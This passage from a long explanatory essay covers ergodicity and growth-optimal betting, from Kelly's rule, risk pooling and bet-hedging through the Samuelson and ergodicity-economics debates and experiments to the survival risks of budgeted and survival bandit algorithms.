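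which is the loss of about 5 per cent a round. Kelly had used the same property of the logarithm. Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic in this way an ergodicity transformation. For additive games it is wealth itself, and for multiplicative games it is the logarithm.

### An absorbing state is a different problem

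The delivery robot's direct route also looks better on average than in a single long run, but its rewards don't multiply. With 90 points for each successful trip and a 1 per cent chance of destruction on each, the expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n).

The safe route earns 80n points over n trips. The direct route still leads after 22 trips, by 1,767 points to 1,760, but the safe route leads from the 23rd. Comparing the routes by number of trips is unfair to the direct route, because each of its trips takes half as long. Over equal times, the safe route takes the lead only after about 1,900 steps, and by then a robot on the direct route has only a 15 per cent chance of still being in service.

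Expected return over a long run therefore already includes the risk of destruction, but discounting can change which route ranks higher. If points lose more than about 0.08 per cent of their value for each step of delay, the direct route has the higher expected return even over an unlimited run. Discounting is also why De Finetti's shareholders accepted certain ruin.

A longer horizon helps with the robot but not with the coin. A surviving robot earns at most 90 points a trip, so the few survivors can't make up for all the destroyed robots. In the coin game, the winners' wealth grows faster than their number falls. Kelly's gambler faced both problems when she staked everything on her noisy wire, and a longer horizon made that ruinous strategy look even better.

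The formal definition does not separate these cases well. The robot's rewards on the direct route are not ergodic, since the expected reward for the first trip is 89 points and the average over any one endless run is zero. But the expected reward for later trips also falls to zero as fewer robots survive. The direct route therefore has a weaker property that Baumann and colleagues call asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the two averages to agree only in the limit. "Heaven or Hell" lacks even this property, because an agent that picks one of the two actions at random always has an expected reward halfway between the high and the low reward, and no single run ever averages that amount.

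### Sharing the winnings

Players can receive the ensemble average if they share their money as a group. Without sharing, the average is only a calculation, and *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) notes that such an exchange of resources is often impossible.

Suppose two players toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after each round. A quarter of the time both get heads and their wealth is multiplied by 1.5. A quarter of the time both get tails and it is multiplied by 0.6. Otherwise it is multiplied by 1.05. Their growth rate is

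¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.002,

so sharing with one other person removes nearly the whole loss. With three players, the game becomes profitable for all of them.

| Players in the pool | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| 100 | +4.9% |

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derive the general rule for wealth that changes continuously. If expected wealth grows at a rate μ with volatility σ, a member of a pool of N grows at

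μ − σ²/(2N).

Sharing makes the swings in wealth smaller, so they reduce growth less, but it does not change anyone's expected wealth. The model assumes that sharing is free and that nobody leaves. After any round, the luckier of two partners could raise her own expected wealth by keeping her winnings, so a pair who cared only about expected wealth would have no reason to stay together. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) adds that the model fits poorly where space or resources limit growth.

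Insurance is a partial form of sharing. Suppose someone with 100 coins has a 5 per cent chance of losing 95 of them. Her expected loss is 4.75 coins, but she could pay a premium of up to 13.9 coins without lowering her growth rate. An insurer with 1,000 coins could take on the risk for only about 5 coins without lowering its own growth rate. Any premium between these two figures raises both growth rates. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, simulated 4,096 agents who could buy such contracts only from their immediate neighbours. All the agents profited from insurance, although lasting clusters of rich and poor agents formed.

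An owner of many delivery robots can also turn an absorbing state into a running cost by immediately replacing each robot that is destroyed. The direct route then earns 89.1 points every 10 steps, minus 1 per cent of the price of a new robot, while the safe route earns 40. The direct route is therefore better as long as a new robot costs less than 4,910 points. Over a long run, it is still the worse choice for an owner whose only robot cannot be replaced.

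### When everyone has the same bad luck

All of this depends on the risks being at least partly independent. If one coin decides the result for every player, they all win or lose together, and sharing makes no difference. With a correlation of ρ between any two members' results, Peters and Adamou find that even an unlimited pool can grow no faster than

μ − ρσ²/2.

Suppose that in each round of the coin game, a common toss decides the result for a newly chosen half of the players, while the others toss their own coins. A very large pool then grows by about 2.5 per cent a round instead of 5. The pool stops growing if the common toss applies to 71 per cent of the players, and shrinks if it applies to more.

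Steiner and colleagues call a risk idiosyncratic if each member of a population faces a separate draw, and aggregate if all of them face the same one. When risks are idiosyncratic, the total wealth of a large population grows at the same rate as expected wealth, even if nobody shares their wealth. In the coin game, the total grows by 5 per cent a round while nearly everyone becomes poor. When risks are aggregate, the whole population follows a single path, and its total grows fastest if its members' combined bets maximise the expected logarithm of the total, as Kelly's rule does.

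The best behaviour can be completely different when individuals share the same risk than when their risks are independent. Steiner and colleagues consider actions that succeed only if they match the state of the world. Suppose that a plant adapted to the coming year's weather leaves three offspring and any other plant leaves none, and that a year is wet with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. If each plant's weather were independent of the others', the population would grow fastest with every plant adapted to wet conditions, and would multiply by 1.8 a year. If all the plants share the same weather, that population dies out in the first dry year. The fastest long-run growth then comes from producing 60 per cent wet-adapted and 40 per cent dry-adapted seeds, just as Kelly's gambler divided her money between heads and tails. This mixed population multiplies by 1.8 in wet years and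 1.2 in dry ones, a long-run growth of about 53 per cent a year.

### Bet-hedging

Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, define a bet-hedger as a strategy that natural selection favours over a rival with higher mean fitness (rate of reproduction), because the bet-hedger's fitness varies less. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes two types. A conservative bet-hedger makes its offspring less sensitive to bad years, while a diversifying one produces different kinds of offspring, so that the same bad year does not affect them all. This protection matters less when individuals' luck is less correlated. Riskier strategies evolved under these conditions in simulations by Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging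 across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, revisit an example with two habitats. In the first, a population multiplies by 1.2 in an average of two generations out of three and by 0.7 in the others. In the second, it always multiplies by 0.98. A population that lives only in the second habitat is sure to shrink, yet long-run growth is highest when about 15 per cent of the offspring go there. The population then grows by about 0.35 per cent a generation, compared with 0.27 per cent if all the offspring go to the first habitat.

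Growth and survival are different goals. A population that is only multiplied by positive numbers never reaches zero, so Okabe and colleagues simulated populations of whole individuals, which can die out by chance. Among populations with the same long-run growth rate, a loss of 5 per cent a generation, those with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. In the two-habitat example, the best division of offspring for survival depended on how many generations the population had to survive. Populations were also much more likely to survive when their members dispersed to places with separate histories of good and bad years.

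## Should one maximise long-run growth or expected utility?

Natural selection determines which strategies survive in a population, but an investor has to choose her own goal. On one view, she should aim for the fastest long-run growth whenever she faces a long series of similar bets. On another, she should maximise expected utility, however long the series is. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the values she attaches to the possible outcomes.

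In 1971 Samuelson used a gamble in which the two goals lead to different bets. In the version given in Fight Finance's *Coin flip games*, a fair coin decides whether each dollar invested becomes $2.70 or $0.30. If a player invests everything in every round, her expected wealth grows by 50 per cent a round, but in the long run her wealth almost surely shrinks by about 10 per cent a round. If she instead invests the Kelly fraction, 42 per cent, and keeps the rest in cash, her expected wealth grows by only 21 per cent a round, but her long-run growth is about 10 per cent a round.

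### The case for growth

After 20 rounds, the Kelly player has a 94 per cent chance of being richer than the player who invests everything, and after 100 rounds the chance is 99.9 per cent. Against a rival whose stake is closer to hers, the chance rises more slowly but still approaches 1. Breiman's theorems also cover rivals who vary their stakes.

She also stays ahead of a rival with a different fixed stake for ever after some point. The economist Harry Markowitz thought this was enough to say that she does better in the long run. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes him with approval, along with his caveat that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not bet as she does.

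Maximising growth also requires less information than maximising expected utility. The Kelly fraction depends only on the odds, while an expected-utility maximiser must also know how much she values each level of wealth. An adviser who manages money for thousands of strangers can estimate the odds of an investment but can't observe their utility functions.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

Samuelson argued against the growth rule for nearly four decades, up to his last letters to Ziemba in 2008. He had earlier attacked the related idea that a long series of favourable bets is safe because the player will almost surely come out ahead. *Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) describes a bet he had offered to colleagues over lunch, in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they did not. One colleague refused, because he would feel the $100 loss more than the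 $200 gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. A hundred bets would have earned him $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson replied with a proof. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets he would want to refuse the last one, so he must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all. More bets make a loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss, which is $10,000 for 100 bets.

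The proof depends heavily on its condition. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be acceptable to someone who would take the single bet when richer. A person who maximises expected log wealth, for example, refuses this bet only if she has less than $200. If the colleague were equally averse to a given dollar risk at every level of wealth, and averse enough to refuse this bet, he would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning a billion dollars, and few people are that cautious. Ross (1999) showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite usual. The colleague's choice may therefore have been reasonable, despite his faulty argument for it.

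He argued that he would probably come out ahead. Samuelson generalised this into a rule of always picking the option more likely to leave the player better off, and showed that it can produce circular preferences. Suppose option X is a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $100, option Y is to do nothing, and option Z is a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 49 per cent chance of gaining $100. A player following the rule prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X unless X wins and Z loses, which happens only 26 per cent of the time, so the player also prefers Z to X.

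Maximising the growth rate avoids such circles because it assigns each strategy a single number. But a defender of growth can't justify it by claiming that the strategy more likely to end up ahead is always better.

Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk. A hundred bets, each to win $2 or lose $1, would earn $50 on average and could lose at most $100. Insurers reduce risk this way when they share it among more owners, as the coin players did by pooling their winnings.

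### A bettor who values every dollar equally

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Samuelson applied his objection to the growth rule itself. He granted that a growth maximiser is almost certain to end up ahead, but denied that she therefore has the highest expected utility. He repeated the concession in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), writing that she would, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

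The simplest counterexample is a bettor who values every extra dollar equally. Her utility is linear in money, so she maximises expected wealth and invests everything in Samuelson's gamble each round. After 20 rounds her expected wealth is about 3,300 times what she started with, compared with 45 times for the Kelly player. She knows that she will probably finish behind the Kelly player, but she accepts this for a 6 per cent chance of finishing ahead with at least 800 times her starting wealth.

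A donor whose cause could use far more money than she will ever have is close to having linear utility. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, described his own preferences in similar terms. But linear utility becomes hard to believe over many rounds. To beat the Kelly player over 100 rounds, the bettor needs at least 66 heads, which would turn $1,000 into about $49 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United States. The last trillion dollars would surely do less good than the first.

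Economists often use a family of utility functions in which a number γ measures risk aversion. When wealth doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. Linear utility is at one end of the family, with γ = 0, so the value stays the same. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth and the value halves. The table shows what players who cannot borrow would invest in Samuelson's gamble.

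| Risk aversion γ | Share invested | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | −10% |
| ½ | 84% | 42% | 0% |
| 1 | 42% | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 8% | 4% | 3% |

Each player invests the same fraction whether one round remains or a thousand, so a longer game does not bring them closer to the Kelly fraction. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* describes Samuelson's similar result that, under certain conditions, investors should hold the same fraction of their money in shares whatever their horizon.

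The two goals diverge widely for the player with γ = 2, whose utility is −1/wealth. If she invested the Kelly fraction, her expected utility would never change, so she would consider any number of rounds as good as not playing. Yet after 100 rounds at the Kelly fraction, the median player has nearly 14,000 times her starting wealth, and fewer than 2 per cent of players have lost money. She gives the gains little weight because her utility can never rise above zero, while rare deep losses can lower it without limit. If she invests 20 per cent instead, her expected utility rises every round.

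Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, agrees with Samuelson that no series of bets is long enough to make Kelly betting safe. In a simulation by Ziemba and Hausch, a player with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14 per cent of the stake. Over 1,000 runs at Kelly stakes, the median player finished with about $17,000, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 13 per cent of runs ended with no gain, and the worst run left $18. When the stakes were halved, the median player finished with about $8,000, fewer than 5 per cent of runs ended with no gain, and the worst run left $145.

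Both sides accept each other's mathematics but disagree about whether a person should want to be almost certainly ahead in the end, even if that means accepting a small risk of a very poor result or giving up a small chance of a very good one. The growth rule avoids a psychological parameter by setting γ to 1 for everyone. This is a sensible default for an adviser with thousands of clients they don't know, but a client who prefers half Kelly is not making a mistake.

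### From Bernoulli to ergodicity economics

The logarithm entered the theory of choice through the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until the first head and receives 1 coin if it comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is infinite, but nobody would give a fortune to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution, which was to average the logarithm of wealth. A player with no other money would then value the game at only 2 coins.

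The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the problem returns if the prizes are larger. If the prize is e^(2^n) when the first head comes on toss n, its expected logarithm is infinite too. Prizes can be chosen to make expected utility infinite for any utility function without an upper limit, so many theorists concluded that utility must be bounded. Peters and Gell-Mann rejected Menger's paper as "persuasive but invalid". The economist Akhil Rao considers the paradox a side issue, writing in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) that most economists don't particularly care about it and have many other solutions, such as doubting that the other party could pay.

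Kelly used the logarithm because log returns add up over repeated bets, and Peters and his colleagues built ergodicity economics on this reasoning. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters accuses economic theory of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". An expected value averages over parallel copies of a person, but she receives only her own outcome. Peters therefore thinks the average should matter to her only if it also describes what happens to her over time. In his view, economists noticed that people do not maximise expected wealth and wrongly explained this by psychology.

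In his alternative, the agent first writes down how wealth changes from round to round. It then finds the ergodicity transformation, the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and chooses the action that makes this function grow fastest on average. This last step has the same form as maximising expected utility, with the transformation in place of the utility function. Each kind of wealth dynamics therefore corresponds to a utility function, which is linear for additive games and logarithmic for multiplicative ones.

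The utility function that maximises growth depends on how wealth changes over time. Suppose a farmer's wealth is the area of a square field, and each year the sides grow or shrink by a random length that doesn't depend on the size of the field. The changes in the length of a side are ergodic, so a farmer who wants the fastest growth should act as if her utility were the square root of her wealth. An economist who watched only her choices might take this for a personal attitude to risk, but Peters suggests that such differences between people may come from their circumstances.

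### The economists' replies

The first objection is that expected utility makes no assumption about ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory applies to a single choice by one person. That person weighs the possible outcomes by their probabilities, but nobody has to receive the average. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage derived the theory from conditions on consistent preferences, without reference to repeated choices or parallel copies of the person. This is a good answer to the charge of a hidden assumption, but it does not show that the growth rate is a bad goal.

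Doctor and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which someone with $10,000 must go through three rounds of process A or process B. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, so she is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth each round by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise, so she has a 99.97 per cent chance of ending with $10 million.

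Almost everyone would choose B, but A has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, wealth changes by −3 a round under A, and under B by an average of

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = −19.

An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example is an argument against using the logarithm, whether to maximise growth or as a utility function. Expected utility theory also allows utility functions with a lower limit, and someone with such a function can choose B.

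Peters responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). One could defend maximising growth by arguing that three rounds are too few for a time average to describe anyone's experience, since the disaster in process B occurs on average only once in 10,000 rounds. But a growth maximiser would then need a separate rule for short games, which the long-run growth rate does not provide.

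A second objection is about what the theory can predict. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides her money between shares and a safe asset. If shares have an expected return of μ above the safe rate and a volatility of σ, she maximises growth by investing a fraction μ/σ² of her money in shares, as under Kelly's rule. To maximise expected utility, she invests μ/(γσ²), where γ is her relative risk aversion. With Thorp's rough figures for American shares, an investor with γ = 1 would hold 2.2 times her capital in shares, and one with γ = 2 would hold 1.1 times.

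Toda then considers an investor who earns an income when young, in middle age and in retirement, and must decide how much to spend at each stage as well as how to invest. Economists can solve this problem once they have specified her preferences, her income and the returns, but Toda sees no solution from ergodicity economics. Doctor and colleagues similarly note that people want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children. An investor who literally followed a rule to make wealth grow as fast as possible would spend nothing.

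Toda goes too far in calling the theory pseudoscience, because he accepts that data on investors could refute its growth rule in the simpler problem. His evidence better supports the charge that the theory is incomplete. His 2024 revision keeps the charge after Peters's group replied to other critics. The group had written that a mapping exists between the two theories, but Toda found it unclear how this would solve the spending problem.

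*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. It argues that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

Eleven supporters of ergodicity economics responded to Ford and Kay in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They took Ford and Kay to be claiming that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains and that it gives the same results as a form of expected utility. They replied that uncertainty is large where the theory applies, and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility in the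 laboratory.

A long game removes almost all the risk for a player who cares about her growth rate, but increases the risk for one who cares about money. For the Kelly player in Samuelson's gamble, the growth rate typically differs from its long-run value by about 4.4 percentage points after 100 rounds, and by only 0.44 points after 10,000. But a typical deviation multiplies or divides her final wealth by about 85 after 100 rounds, and by more than 10^19 after 10,000.

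In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) wrote that Hulme and colleagues had misinterpreted them and left their criticism unanswered. The reply from Hulme and colleagues does answer one objection, because a theory that makes different predictions from its rival is more than a new description of it. Laboratory results can't settle the other objections, because they don't establish that expected utility assumes ergodicity or how much Toda's investor should spend.

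### Experiments with both kinds of gamble

The theories make different predictions when the same person plays both an additive and a multiplicative game. If she maximises growth, her choices should fit γ = 0 in the additive game and γ = 1 in the multiplicative one. If she has a fixed attitude to risk, the same γ should fit both.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people on two days. Each day the participants received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and saw a series of images that each changed the amount. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their wealth by a factor between roughly one half and two. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, where each gamble was a coin toss between two of the images. At the end of each day,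 the experimenters drew ten of the chosen gambles at random and paid out the result. People's choices fitted roughly linear utility on the additive day and roughly logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day.

Doctor and colleagues questioned this interpretation. Participants couldn't see how their choices affected their wealth, which is harder to judge when gains multiply. People usually become more cautious when probabilities are unclear, so this difficulty alone could explain the extra caution on the multiplicative day. The experimenters also kept final payments between 0 and 4,000 kroner, so neither game was purely additive or multiplicative.

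*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which gave a mixed result. Participants were more risk-averse in the multiplicative game only when they had to decide under time pressure.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger test that answered some of the criticism. The researchers recruited 68 people in Copenhagen without quantitative training and analysed the choices of 58. Everyone played both games on one day, in random order, with a break between them. Participants started each game with 1,000 points, saw their wealth on screen throughout, and made 160 choices with 2.2 seconds for each. Every choice changed their points immediately. Their bonus was proportional to their final points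 and averaged about $75.

The researchers offered only pairs of gambles in which neither gamble was better on both heads and tails. In the multiplicative game, for example, one gamble multiplies wealth by 2.164 or 0.427 and another by 1.184 or 1.006. The first raises expected wealth by 30 per cent and the second by 10 per cent. But a player who repeatedly took the first would lose about 4 per cent a round in the long run, while one who repeatedly took the second would gain about 9 per cent.

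| Game | Growth prediction for γ | Group estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.27 |
| Multiplicative | 1 | 1.06 | 0.66 to 1.46 |

All 58 participants had a higher estimated γ in the multiplicative game. The statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes people look more alike than they are, but separate estimates for each person also showed the shift. People who were more cautious than others in one game tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44).

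The visible points removed much of the uncertainty in the first experiment, and participants learned the images about equally well in both games. Skjold and colleagues also reanalysed the choices of Meder's participants and found a similar shift, although those participants were generally more risk-averse than the growth rule predicts. Peters and Hulme co-authored the 2026 study, so it does not independently confirm their theory.

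### Could expected utility explain the results?

Skjold and colleagues compared the growth rule with what they call a specific interpretation of expected utility, in which a person applies one fixed utility function to her points after each choice. Doctor and colleagues had argued that this is the wrong comparison for such games, because a player should apply her utility function to the final payment, which is all she receives.

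Suppose a player has 1,000 points and expects to gain another 4,000 in the rest of an additive game. If her utility is the logarithm of her final points, she judges a risk of 400 points against a total of 5,000. An observer who compares the risk with her current 1,000 points would measure γ as 0.2. In a multiplicative game, later gains multiply her current points, so the same observer would measure γ as exactly 1. One fixed utility function can therefore produce a pattern close to the one in the experiments.

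If this explanation is right, the player's measured γ should rise during the additive game, because fewer gains lie ahead and her current points approach her final total. It should go from 0.2 at the start to 0.6 halfway through and 1 at the end, and the difference between the two games should disappear. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in risk aversion in the first and second halves of the choices, which counts against this explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because they ran the check to rule out continued learning and also adjusted participants' points when these became very high or low.

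The multiplicative game raises another problem for expected utility. A bonus of about $75 is small beside most people's savings, so someone who counted her savings as part of her wealth would have been almost neutral towards risk in both games, unless she was extraordinarily risk-averse. Expected utility therefore fits the results only if people treated the game as separate from the rest of their money. Growth maximisation also requires an assumption, that people followed a long-run rule in a game that ended after 160 choices.

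## How should an agent explore on a budget it can exhaust?

Players in the experiment by Meder and colleagues saw how each image affected their money before they chose between gambles. An agent in a bandit problem, by contrast, learns what an option (an "arm") does only by choosing it (a "pull"), and each pull can use up part of the reserve it needs for later ones.

How cautiously the agent should explore depends on what a pull does to the budget and on when play stops.

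| Problem | Effect of a pull | When play stops |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted bandit | Lowers the budget | When the budget runs out |
| Bandit with knapsacks | Uses up one or more resources, including time | When any resource runs out |
| Survival bandit | Raises or lowers the budget | At a fixed horizon, or earlier if the budget runs out |

### When the budget always runs out

In a budgeted bandit, every pull costs money. Suppose an agent has 10 coins left, arm A costs 6 and pays 7, and arm B costs 5 and pays 5.5. A pays more per coin, but the agent can afford only one pull of A, which pays 7, or two pulls of B, which pay 11. Even an agent that knew all the rewards would have to work out which affordable combination of pulls pays the most, like someone packing a knapsack. *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) gives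 two algorithms whose regret grows at most with the logarithm of the budget, and proves that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Doubling the budget therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound on the regret.

Every agent in this problem runs out of money, even one that knows everything, so running out is not a failure. The agent only has to get good value for what it spends.

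*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) extended the problem to several resources. In one example, a shop with limited stock and a limited number of customers has to find out what price to charge. In the version Slivkins gives in his textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), unsold items are worth nothing at the end.

Suppose the shop has 300 coats and expects 1,000 customers, of whom 20 per cent would buy a coat at £100 and 50 per cent would buy one at £60. If the shop always charges £100, it sells about 200 coats for £20,000. If it always charges £60, it sells out after about 600 customers and earns £18,000. But if it charges £100 to two thirds of the customers and £60 to the rest, it sells about 133 coats at the higher price and 167 at the lower, and earns about £23,300. A mixture can therefore beat either price alone, so the agent must learn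 which mixture to use, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it only has to find the best single arm.

A linear programme finds the best mixture. Let p_x be the share of rounds in which the agent pulls arm x, r_x the arm's average reward, and c_xj the amount of resource j it uses on average. With a budget B of each resource and T rounds, the programme is to maximise

Σ p_x r_x, subject to Σ p_x c_xj ≤ B/T for every resource j, and Σ p_x ≤ 1.

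Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) measure regret against a benchmark of this form in *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*. No algorithm can expect to earn more than T times the solution, because the share of pulls it gives each arm must, on average, satisfy the same constraints. The £23,300 is such a limit, and a real shop would earn a little less even if it knew its customers' habits, since by chance it would sell out early or have coats left over.

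Badanidiyuru and colleagues compare their algorithms with the best policy that knows all the averages. If OPT is that policy's expected reward, m the number of arms and B the smallest budget, the regret of their main algorithm is at most

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B),

apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can have a better guarantee, again apart from such factors. If every budget and the number of rounds grow a hundredfold, the bound grows only tenfold, so the regret becomes a smaller share of the reward.

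The algorithm gives each resource a weight, which it adjusts as it plays. In each round it estimates every arm's reward and resource use optimistically, then pulls the arm with the most estimated reward per unit of weighted resource use. This optimism leads it to try arms it knows little about. The budget can cover this exploration if it is large enough to test each arm many times. With ten arms and a budget of 10 units, however, the second term of the bound is as large as OPT, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reward.

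### When the reserve may survive

Perotto and colleagues' survival bandit mainly concerns small budgets. In the version that Riou and colleagues analyse, the agent starts with a budget B, plays for up to T rounds, and gains or loses at most one unit per pull. A good agent may earn an amount proportional to T, which can be thousands of times its starting budget.

A run that ends in ruin leaves the agent about B units down under any policy. Over a long horizon, nearly all the reward therefore comes from the runs that survive, and for any sensible policy

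expected reward ≈ probability of survival × expected reward if ruin were impossible.

Most of the risk of ruin comes early. An agent that is still playing after √T rounds has usually built up a reserve of about order √T, and its remaining risk is small. Ordinary bandit algorithms explore most in the early rounds, when exploring is most dangerous for a survival bandit. Near the end, the risk can fall to zero. If the agent knows that 50 rounds remain and it has more than 50 units, it can't go broke and can explore freely.

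In an ordinary bandit problem, good algorithms have sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Using an argument about only the first pull, Riou and colleagues prove that no policy achieves this for every set of arms when ruin is possible.

Take two arms that each pay +1 or −1, one of which wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The agent has 10 units and doesn't know which arm is which. If it knew, it would always pull the good arm, and by the gambler's ruin formula its probability of ruin would be (2/3)^10, or 1.73 per cent. Suppose instead that it chooses its first arm at random, and that someone then tells it which arm is good. It has an even chance of continuing with 11 units or with 9, so its probability of ruin is

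½ × (2/3)^11 + ½ × (2/3)^9 = 1.88 per cent.

One uninformed pull has raised the risk of ruin by about 0.14 percentage points. A surviving agent earns 0.2 units a round, so the extra risk lowers its expected earnings by about 29 units over 100,000 rounds and about 290 over a million. If ruin were impossible, the same pull would lower them by 0.2 units, however long the game lasted.

An agent that always starts with arm 1 avoids this loss if arm 1 is good, but loses twice as much if arm 2 is good instead. With K arms, every policy has some arm that it tries first with probability at most 1/K. If that arm is the only good one, the policy has linear regret.

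### The price of not knowing

A real agent gets no such help after its first pull. One cautious plan is to set aside 5 units for each arm and to stop pulling an arm when its 5 units, plus anything it has won, are gone. The bad arm is certain to use up its share if the agent keeps pulling it. The agent therefore goes broke if the good arm uses up its share too, which has probability (2/3)^5, or 13.2 per cent. Not knowing which arm is good has made ruin more than seven times as likely.

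A cleverer plan can't avoid this risk of ruin. If both arms were bad and won only 40 per cent of the time, any policy would end in ruin. In one such run, arm 1 loses x units on balance and arm 2 loses the other 10 − x. If arm 1 were really the good arm, each of its wins would be 1.5 times as likely and each of its losses two thirds as likely, so the whole run would be (2/3)^x times as likely. If arm 2 were the good arm, the factor would be (2/3)^(10−x). The average of these two factors is smallest at x = 5, where both equal (2/3)^5, so no policy can bring the chance of ruin, averaged over the two cases, below (2/3)^5.

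The probability of ruin, averaged over the two possibilities, is therefore at least 13.2 per cent under every policy, even if the agent knows that one arm wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The agent can lower its risk in one case only by raising it in the other. If it sets aside 7 units for arm 1 and 3 for arm 2, its probability of ruin is 5.9 per cent if arm 1 is good and 29.6 per cent if arm 2 is. This split makes sense only if the agent already has a reason to favour arm 1.

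When only one of K arms is profitable and the agent doesn't know which, its chance of survival is the same as if it knew the arm but started with 1/K of the reserve. With two arms the agent needs 20 units to bring its risk of ruin back down to 1.7 per cent, and with ten arms it needs 100. The risk is lower if several arms are profitable. If the second arm won 55 per cent of the time instead of 40, an agent that split 10 units equally between the two arms would have a 4.8 per cent risk of ruin.

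Riou and colleagues prove a general bound for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Let arm k win with probability p_k and lose with probability q_k, and divide the budget into shares B_k. The bound is the product, over all the arms, of the probability that each would exhaust its own share:

Π min[1, (q_k/p_k)^(B_k)].

If a policy has a lower probability of ruin than this for some set of arms, it has a higher one for another set. A policy is called Pareto-optimal if no other policy can do better for one set of arms without doing worse for another. No policy is best for all sets of arms, so Pareto-optimality is the most an algorithm can achieve. Like the example above, the proof compares how likely the same losing run is under different assumptions about the arms.

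### The safest arm and the best arm

If every pull wins or loses one unit, the arm with the highest average reward also offers the best chance of survival. If a pull can also leave the budget unchanged, a different arm may offer the best chance, because the probability of ruin depends on the ratio of losses to wins, while the average reward depends on the difference between them.

Riou and colleagues test their algorithms on an example with three arms and a budget of 9 units.

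| Arm | Wins | Losses | Average reward | Ruin if the agent uses only this arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these numbers would start with arm 2 and switch to arm 1 once its budget could probably absorb the larger swings. Suppose it switches when its budget reaches 50 units, which takes about 820 rounds on average. It gives up about 41 units of reward while it waits, but its total probability of ruin stays close to 0.2 per cent. Over 20,000 rounds it earns about 1,950 units on average, compared with about 1,730 if it uses only arm 1 and about 1,000 if it uses only arm 2.

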